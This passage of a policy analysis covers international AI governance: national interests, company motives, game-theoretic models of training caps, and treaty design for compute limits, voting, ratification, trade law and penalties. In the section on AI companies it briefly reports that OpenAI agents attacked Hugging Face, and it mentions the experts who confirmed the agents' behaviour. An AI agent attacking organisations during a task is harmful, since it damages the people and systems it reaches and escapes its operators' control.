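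Chatham House thinks China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. That objection would rule out many tests of dangerous abilities, but not necessarily a count of chips or a power meter outside a data centre, since neither shows what is in a model.

### France, Britain and the EU

France argues that the Security Council should be involved because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot also cites the summer's break-ins, which happened even though the companies had promised better security. He thinks it would be naive to assume that governments know about every such incident. At the meeting, he urged countries to write common rules within the UN. He expects this to take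 a long time but calls the process irreversible.

The EU would gain from common rules on use because its AI Act already imposes duties on companies that sell there. If other countries adopted similar duties, European developers would be at less of a disadvantage outside Europe. Chatham House reports that France and Germany earlier lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the models on which other AI products are built. France may support international rules now partly because rules that also bind foreign competitors are easier to accept than rules that mainly affect companies at home.

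The EU and Britain want investment, which works against strict rules. Chatham House finds that the EU has moved from safety towards competitiveness, partly out of fear of American retaliation. Britain's foreign secretary told the Council that people can get AI's full benefits only if safeguards are in place, but the British government has put more effort into attracting American investment than into the AI law it promised.

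Rules on concentration would have both benefits and drawbacks for the EU too. They could give European customers more choice of cloud provider. But the Dutch government now bars ASML, a Dutch company, from exporting some of its chipmaking machines to China, and a duty to supply every country that meets the safety rules could force the government to allow those exports.

### Countries that need compute or investment

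Moses Jeres of Zambia's UN mission said in July that the biggest obstacle for most African countries is a lack of compute, more than a lack of ambition or talent. Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, added that developing countries need the means to build and adapt AI as well as access to finished products. Both spoke at a Chinese briefing on the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Pakistan helped found.

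These countries have reason to be wary of safety rules written elsewhere. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A safety certificate that a poor country cannot afford to obtain would have much the same effect as an export ban.

The Group of 77 and China includes states with different priorities. Liberia's ambassador told the Council not to wait for a collapse before organising a common defence, and warned against both too much and too little regulation. A country with weak cyber defences and hardly any AI companies might well want strict rules for foreign developers, provided it didn't have to enforce them itself.

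Middle powers often want both rules and investment. Chatham House argues that worry about losing access to advanced AI has made them less willing to regulate it strictly. Canada, for example, would benefit if every country required American developers to report incidents, but it might lose a planned data centre if it were the only country to do so.

### Support for one kind of rule without the other

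| Government | Common testing and incident reporting | Limits on concentration, or guaranteed access |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Learns of foreign accidents sooner, but its companies have less freedom | Loses part of its lead and its power to refuse chips |
| China | Learns of foreign accidents sooner, but may have to let outsiders examine its developers | Gets more chips, but may have to guarantee exports of rare earths |
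| EU | Foreign competitors get duties like those in the AI Act | More choice of cloud provider, but possible duties for ASML |
| Middle powers | Better protection, with some risk to investment | Safer supplies, though South Korea's memory makers could face limits |
| Poorest countries | Better protection, if somebody else pays for enforcement | Compute that they could not otherwise afford |

A rule on use burdens a country more if it has many developers, while a rule on concentration burdens it more if it controls a scarce part of the supply chain. Both conditions apply to the United States, so it has the most to lose. It could still support a narrow rule on use, such as a ban on helping people make biological weapons, because the rule would protect its own citizens, among others, without reducing its lead. Guaranteeing other countries 30 percent of all new chips would offer it no comparable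 benefit.

Pakistan's interests are nearly the reverse. It would gain from guaranteed access to chips, while a strict testing regime might give suppliers a reason to refuse it chips. A treaty that combined the two could attract both countries, but each would have to accept the part it liked less.

Governments may also support a principle but oppose its consequences for their own country. China objects to technological barriers, yet it restricted exports of rare earths in 2025. A general rule against using supplies as leverage would protect China from American chip controls, but it would also take away one of China's best ways to respond to them.

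### Why would AI companies ask for rules?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace the frontier", meaning slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the idea but did not help work out the details.

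Amodei and Altman then took proposals to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted to begin with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to check one another's commitments, common tests for dangerous models and an international alert system. Altman asked for common standards and fast incident reports. Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that decisions about AI should not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone".

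Companies have commercial reasons to want common standards, which would spare them repeated tests. A rule that binds everybody lets a company spend time on safety without losing customers to a less careful rival. Developers also have a legal reason to involve governments, because competitors that agree among themselves to slow development might breach competition law.

Critics suspect that international rules would give the leading companies a commercial advantage as well as improving safety. Roytburg points out that well-funded companies can most easily meet the testing and verification requirements that Altman and Amodei propose. Both men's companies also sell closed models, so rules that discouraged open-weight releases would weaken some of their competitors. Yoshua Bengio told the Council that many people think the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. He disagreed, because independent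 experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour.

A slowdown would protect the leading developers if it also stopped everyone behind them, because the present ranking would last as long as the rule did. If the rule applied only to models above the current frontier, smaller developers could keep improving and catch up. "Pace the frontier" sounds closer to this second rule, which would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than their followers, but Altman, Musk and Hassabis have not given the details that would decide this.

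A company's support for a rule would be more revealing if the rule clearly worked against its interests. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. The earlier slowdown makes the promise more believable, but it also weakens the common claim that competition leaves developers no choice. Bengio rejected that claim outright, calling the race "the product of choices" that the companies had made. None of the proposals that Xinhua attributes to Altman and Amodei would limit how much compute a company may own.

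Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that the biggest risk was an imbalance of power, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. When the OpenAI agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models kept his staff from using them for defence, so they turned to an open-weight Chinese model. He suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents do. Delangue also has commercial interests, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models and Nvidia has agreed to buy the company.

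Chipmakers and cloud companies may want different rules from the ones developers want. A cap on training runs could reduce orders for Nvidia's chips, while a ban on export controls would increase them. Amazon could accept tests of Anthropic's models but oppose a rule requiring it to rent chips to Anthropic's rivals on equal terms. Roytburg also cites Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as a sign that American technology companies do not all support Altman and Amodei.

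### What could the new US Congress change?

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) argues that this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, although AI does not seem to have decided many votes. Trump could still veto a law, and overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each house. He has shown little interest in new rules. Before his September meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail.

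Congress can act in some ways without the president's agreement. Its committees can demand documents and call company executives to testify. It can also attach AI provisions to laws the president needs, such as the annual defence act. A reporting duty passed this way could also cover harm to foreigners.

Candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). These issues could lead to rules on how AI is used or where companies build data centres, but they give voters no obvious reason to care whether Kenya can buy chips. Opposition in American towns might push some data centres abroad, but American companies would probably still own them.

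Members of Congress who want a slower pace also have to answer the argument about China. Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI experts to a discussion at the Capitol in April 2026, where they described China's work on AI safety. Wong and Fedasiuk treat the experts' appearance as part of a Chinese diplomatic campaign. In September, Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Even a Congress that supported such a ban might insist that China adopt it first, and many members of both parties favour strict chip controls.

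### Military customers in commercial clouds

In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts together worth up to $9 billion. These hyperscalers also serve hospitals, shops and AI developers. The American government therefore has military as well as economic reasons to keep these companies large and under American law.

Other countries' armed forces use the same companies, which makes concentration a military problem for them too. In August 2025, The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, partly in the Netherlands. Microsoft investigated and ended the unit's access to some services the next month. Many people welcomed the decision, but it also showed defence ministries that a foreign company could withdraw a service they relied on.

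Military work also makes inspection harder. A state may refuse to let foreigners into a building where its armed forces process intelligence. The Pentagon keeps its most secret cloud systems in separate facilities, so a treaty could exempt those and cover the rest. Under nuclear inspection agreements, a state can similarly withdraw material from inspection for use in submarine reactors.

The exemption would have to be very small. If the United States holds 72 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, it has about 14.4 million. Exempting 5 percent would leave 720,000 uninspected, enough for about 22 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP if each used 32,000 chips for 90 days. China would be unlikely to accept that without a similar exemption, and then neither government could be sure that the other was complying with a cap on training.

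Both governments say they want people to stay in control of AI. Fu told the Council that countries should avoid an arms race and that humans must always make the final decision when armed forces use AI. But Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen, China's disarmament ambassador, has called military use of AI an irreversible trend. A promise about who decides to fire a weapon would not limit how much compute an army may use.

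### Three possible games

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to limit large training runs. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, distinguishes three situations that look the same to an observer because in each, neither government limits anything. The table ranks the four possible results for one government from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Result | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
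|---|---|---|---|
| Both limit training | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Neither limits training | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only the other government does | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Only this government does | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by racing, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the other accepts limits, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. If both reason this way, both race and get 2, although each would prefer the 3 from mutual limits. Inspections with penalties can solve this, provided that a government would lose more by cheating than it would gain. The prospect of future cooperation can also help, but less so if a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will win permanently.

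In an assurance game, a government prefers to limit training if the other does too, and races only because it fears being left behind. If the ranks are treated as amounts and *p* is the chance that the other government keeps its limits, limiting training is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Limiting is therefore better once *p* is above 50 percent. If being left behind were a disaster worth −5 instead of 1, *p* would have to be above 87.5 percent. Good inspections could give a government that confidence even without penalties.

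Deadlock means that a government prefers an unrestricted race to mutual limits. If the leading country has this preference, better inspections won't help, because it doesn't want an agreement in the first place. It might change its mind if its lead shrank, if a serious accident made racing look more dangerous, or if other countries offered it something valuable in return.

The Trump administration's statements on training caps best fit deadlock. Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and Chatham House sees no incentive for the United States to restrain its AI industry by treaty. But public statements can be bargaining positions. The administration also proposed the channel for incident warnings, three days before Trump's appointee told the Council to beware of global governance. Warnings are closer to an assurance game because both the United States and China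 want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, a danger Xiao (2026) describes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

The deadlock over the distribution of chips seems to have causes beyond any one president's policies. Biden's government supported UN work on AI but also wrote the Diffusion Rule, which would have kept most compute in the United States and allied countries. The Trump administration kept chip export controls out of its September talks with China on AI, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That ruled out one of the more obvious trades, in which China would accept limits on training in return for chips.

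China's preferences are harder to determine. A country that is behind has reason to call for cooperation in all three games, because limits would slow the leader most and it gives up nothing as long as the leader refuses. China may want mutual limits, or it may only want the United States to slow down while Chinese developers catch up. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that China has not published a clear agenda for its talks with the United States.

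If the American lead causes the deadlock, American officials should become more interested in limits as Chinese models improve. Xiao describes how the Chinese model Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley by nearly matching the best American models. Officials in Washington responded by discussing sanctions on Chinese AI companies, but the two governments also began their dialogue within months, so the episode doesn't settle whether the lead is the cause.

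An actual offer would provide better evidence of why the governments disagree. China could offer to let inspectors count the chips in its ten largest data centres, without access to models, if the United States did the same. If the United States refused even after the two governments had agreed how to protect secrets, that would point to deadlock. If the United States accepted and China then withdrew, that would suggest China had wanted American restraint without matching it. If both let the inspectors in but cheated whenever they thought they could avoid detection, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and penalties would matter more than trust.

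## Which institutional problems would remain if governments agreed?

In 2023 the members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes the rules for shipping, agreed to cut the industry's greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by about 2050. In April 2025 they approved a draft rule that would charge ships for their emissions, but they still have not adopted it. The latest talks ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the rule would now enter into force in 2029 and the first compliance period would start in 2030.

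A treaty on AI compute could run into problems similar to those in international shipping regulation. Private companies own most compute, as they own most ships, and they operate in many countries at once.

### Choosing a forum

The UN's Global Dialogue is open to every member state but cannot negotiate a treaty. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) acknowledges that the G7 and the OECD can agree on technical standards faster. Most countries, however, belong to neither. The paper reports that 2,220 AI governance initiatives existed worldwide in November 2025, but that 118 countries had no part in the international ones. China's World AI Cooperation Organization is a more recent initiative. If that organization and the OECD defined an AI incident differently, governments could choose whichever definition required less of their companies.

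Camelli and de Mooij propose a single framework with separate annexes on subjects such as model testing and access to compute. Negotiators could finish the easier annexes first. But if countries could sign them separately, the United States might accept common tests and skip the annex on access, which would undo the bargain that could attract poorer countries.

The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in a committee of 18 countries, the UN General Assembly endorsed the text, and the existing International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took on the inspections. Governments could draft and endorse an AI treaty the same way, but they have no existing agency to carry out inspections. Scholefield and colleagues note that some researchers would rather coordinate existing bodies than found a new one, because they doubt that governments will ratify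 a treaty soon.

### A small club or a universal treaty?

A universal treaty leaves companies fewer places to escape the rules and gives every country a say, but it is harder to negotiate. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the UN's central difficulty, because the broad membership that makes its decisions legitimate also tends to reduce them to the weakest terms all members will accept.

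A club can start with the United States and China, which together received 82 percent of the compute supplied since 2022. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped advanced development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up, so they would have roughly that long to recruit everyone else who could build advanced models.

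The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that a club of countries can grow quickly. Two dozen countries and the European Community signed it in 1987, and every UN member has since joined. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Doing the same for AI would be harder, because the United States wanted the ozone treaty and industry could replace the chemicals and keep making refrigerators.

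The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate export controls, grew from seven countries in the 1970s to 48. It still decides by consensus, so any member can block a new one, and India has been waiting to join since 2016. An AI group that expects to grow would do better to settle its voting rules while it is small.

### Consensus, majorities and vetoes

*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) compares 366 proposals made since 1991 at the Antarctic Treaty meetings, where the countries with decision-making rights act by consensus. Countries adopted a text at the first meeting considerably more often when a proposal amended existing arrangements than when it called for new ones. They seldom recorded a refusal of the new ones, and more often postponed them or agreed in principle without adopting anything. Amendments may be less controversial, but the pattern is a reason to put adjustable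 limits into an AI treaty from the start.

A vote can overcome a single country's objection. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

Each of the IMO's 176 members also has one vote. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) reports that 63 delegations endorsed the emissions rule in April 2025, although the United States had walked out and threatened the rule's supporters. Formal adoption needs two-thirds of the parties to the relevant part of the pollution treaty, according to ENGINE's *US renews threat against IMO states backing Net-Zero Framework*. Before the October meeting, Washington threatened port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs. Then 57 countries backed a Saudi motion to postpone the decision,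 according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025).

A year later most countries still supported the rule, but delegates agreed to continue from a weaker text, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would find it harder to write the guidelines and set up verification. Majority voting removes a powerful country's formal veto, but that country can still punish those who vote against it.

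The UN Security Council can bind every UN member without each one ratifying a treaty. In 2004 it used this power to require all countries to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. It could require laws on large training runs in the same way, but the resolution would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States).

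### Ratification and withdrawal

The nuclear test ban treaty has still not taken effect, thirty years after the UN General Assembly adopted it. All 44 countries named in the treaty must ratify it first, and nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can stop one. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, when only 48 senators voted for it. The Democrats' new majority is too small to approve an AI treaty without Republican votes. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but a successor can cancel it just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again in Trump's second term.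 Congress usually approves trade agreements with an ordinary law, which needs simple majorities in both houses and is harder for a president to undo.

The Montreal Protocol had a more practical condition for taking effect, requiring 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It entered into force less than 16 months after the first signatures. If negotiators applied the same rule to compute, only the United States could block the treaty alone, because all other countries together have less than a third of the world's compute.

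Countries also want to know how they can leave a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the treaty started building one, members could withdraw in time to stay ahead. In an earlier survey of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less. Four months would give members much less protection if the United States left, since it would already have the chips.

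### Money and staff

The UN gave the Global Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so the Dialogue relies on voluntary contributions and existing organisations. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how little an agreement can do with so few resources. It has almost 190 parties, but its support unit has about four people and it has no inspectors.

The International Maritime Organization charges its members mainly according to the size of their registered fleets. An AI agency that charged by compute would get most of its budget from the United States and could hardly operate if that money stopped. The UN caps any member's share of its regular budget at 22 percent, but late American payments have still left it short of cash.

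A fee on new chips would spread the cost among buyers. If the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grew to 2.6 times its size in a year, it would gain 32 million. A fee of $10 on each would raise $320 million and add well under 1 percent to the price. Trump would probably object. Zaritsky and Patrick argue that his government objects less to a charge on shipping than to the U.S. Treasury neither collecting nor spending the money. Governments could reduce that objection by collecting the chip fee themselves and passing on an agreed amount, but the agency would again depend on their willingness to pay.

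Staff may be scarcer than money. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both the United States and China, authority rests with officials who lack expertise in testing models, not with the people who know most about it. The two countries held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not continue under the next US president. The Asia Society says this was mainly because the channel was staffed by general diplomats and security officials instead of institutions that could test models and act on the results.

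Governments could lend specialists to the agency. The US Los Alamos National Laboratory has trained IAEA inspectors for decades, and US nuclear experts have tested Anthropic's models for weapons risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

### How quickly does a threshold go out of date?

Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP when talks begin, and negotiators set the treaty's threshold there to cover only the leading developers. If training compute doubles every six months, it grows 256-fold over four years of negotiation. The largest run then uses 2.56 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the treaty covers every run at least 1/256 that size. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts actual growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, which would mean a 625-fold increase over four years.

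A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which now costs about $220 million, would also get cheaper. AI chips have recently delivered 49 percent more computing per dollar each year. If rental prices fell at the same rate, the run would cost about $45 million after four years, which many more companies could afford.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with extreme scenarios for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast fewer, with a median of 81 by the end of 2028. Both forecasts are more than a year old, but under either, an agency planned for a dozen models would soon face several times as many.

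A formula could prevent this by setting the treaty's threshold at a tenth of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect such a threshold to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. If the largest run grew fivefold each year, a record-setting run would fall below the threshold after about 17 months, so the formula would not suit a treaty aimed at a fixed danger such as help with biological weapons. The agency would also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

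### Changing the rules without a new treaty

Older shipping conventions required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment before it took effect. IMO's *Conventions* reports that none of the amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea that were adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances. Under the "tacit acceptance" procedure in the 1974 convention, an amendment to most of the technical rules takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

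The Montreal Protocol allows faster changes, called adjustments, to the limits on chemicals it already covers. Parties must try to reach consensus but can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote as a last resort, according to the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. Adjustments bind all parties, even those that voted against them, and normally take effect six months after the official notice, as the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* shows. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* shows that parties have used the procedure repeatedly since 1990. Adding a new group of chemicals still requires an amendment that countries ratify one by one.

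| Method | Usual time from decision to effect | Growth in training compute meanwhile | Can one country refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment that two-thirds must accept | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Yes, by not accepting |
| Tacit acceptance | 18–24 months | 8- to 16-fold | Yes, by objecting |
| Montreal adjustment | 6 months | 2-fold | Only by leaving the treaty |
| Threshold set by formula | None | None | Only by leaving the treaty |

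An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes at least a year, including the six months or more that members must circulate it before a vote. If training compute doubles every six months, as the growth figures assume, it would grow fourfold in that year.

These procedures would work differently for AI because one country has so much of the world's compute. If parties with half of the compute could block a change, as parties with half of the tonnage can in shipping, the United States could do so alone. The Montreal Protocol once had a similar rule that required the majority to represent at least half of total consumption. An amendment published by UNEP replaced it with separate majorities of developing countries and of the rest. An AI treaty could require separate majorities of countries with much compute and countries with little. If the first group had ten members and all of them voted,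 the United States would need four other members to vote with it to block a change.

Members would still have to defend the procedure for accepting rules. In October 2025 the United States proposed requiring each country's explicit acceptance of the shipping emissions rule (Wittels, 2025, *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*). Chipmaking countries would have even more power to resist. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes chips with built-in controls, points out that a country with its own factories could make chips without them. According to the paper, governments would renegotiate the thresholds continuously.

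### Companies with data centres in several countries

A treaty binds the states that join it, so an AI agency created by one could not give Microsoft orders. Each member would have to pass its own law requiring companies to comply. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia through a subsidiary in Singapore and rents it to a French developer. All four governments might claim authority over the data centre, or each might leave regulating it to the others.

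Shipping conventions divide such responsibilities. The country where a ship is registered, called the flag state, certifies the ship and punishes most violations. Many owners register their ships abroad, in countries such as Panama and Liberia, so the conventions also give powers to the country whose port the ship enters. Under the 1974 safety convention, port inspectors can detain a ship that clearly does not match its certificate. Ports in member countries can also enforce the rules on ships from countries outside the treaty.

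For compute, the host country could take the main responsibility, because it can send inspectors into the building. The company's home country would act if the host did not. Countries where customers live could refuse services from uncertified data centres, as ports stop unsafe ships. This would be harder to enforce than port controls, because a ship must enter a port to deliver its cargo, but a data centre can serve customers from anywhere.

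Companies might also sue governments under investment treaties, which let foreign investors claim compensation before an international tribunal. In 2011 a Hong Kong subsidiary of Philip Morris used one to challenge Australia's law on plain cigarette packets. The tribunal dismissed the case four years later, but the defence cost Australia millions of dollars. A poorer country might drop a rule to avoid that expense. An AI treaty would therefore need a clause that barred its members from bringing or allowing such claims against one another.

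### Conflicts with trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from banning exports or treating one member's trade worse than another's. Refusing chips to countries without a safety certificate could break both rules. Governments would probably rely on the security exception, which lets a country protect its essential security interests in certain situations, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". It also covers some trade in military supplies.

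In 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of the national security exception against Ukraine, but held that panels may check whether the exception's conditions are met. In 2022 other panels rejected the American argument that it justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed, which left the rulings without legal effect because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A permanent licensing system for chips fits poorly under an exception for emergencies, but a country that lost such a case could also block the ruling by appealing.

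A waiver from WTO rules would be safer. In 2003 WTO members granted one for the Kimberley Process, whose participants trade rough diamonds only with one another to keep out stones that finance wars. A waiver for chips would formally need approval from three-quarters of WTO members, though they usually decide by consensus. Without a waiver, members of an AI treaty could agree that its rules override trade law among themselves, but outsiders would keep their right to complain. They might not use that right, since no country has brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

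Some trade agreements also restrict what inspectors may demand. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, signed in 2018, bars each government from requiring a foreign company to hand over its source code as a condition of selling software. Regulators may still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection. This exception might not cover routine checks of every large training run, or let a regulator pass the code to an international agency. It is also unclear whether such bans protect a model's parameters, which are numbers produced by training rather than instructions written by programmers. A treaty could settle both questions by expressly allowing confidential inspections.

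### Penalties and who pays for them

Finke assumes that major powers could not shut down one another's AI development, and therefore expects damage to the offender's reputation to be the main penalty for a breach. Stronger penalties usually hurt others too.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Public finding of a breach | The agency | Almost nobody |
| Loss of votes or shared compute | The members together | Researchers in the offending country |
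| Fine on a company | A national regulator | Possibly its customers |
| No new chips | Countries that supply them | Chipmakers and their workers |
| Ban on AI services | Countries where customers live | Those customers |
| Tariffs or financial sanctions | Individual countries or the Security Council | Importers, exporters and consumers |

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, penalizing a country by cancelling an order for 100,000 chips, like the one placed by the imaginary country Kestria, would cost the sellers about $3 billion. Most of the loss would fall on Nvidia and its suppliers, which gives the United States, Taiwan and South Korea a reason to overlook a breach. Nvidia would lose little when chips are scarce, because it could sell them to someone else, but when they are plentiful, members might have to share the loss through a common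 fund.

The Security Council could impose sanctions on Kestria, but not on the United States or China, since each can veto them. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a veto could not block the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

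An AI treaty could automatically stop chip deliveries to a country 30 days after inspectors reported a breach, unless members voted to continue them. The offender's allies could then not protect it by blocking a decision. The rule would be effective against a country that imports its chips, but the United States could keep buying from Nvidia unless Taiwan stopped making Nvidia's chips.
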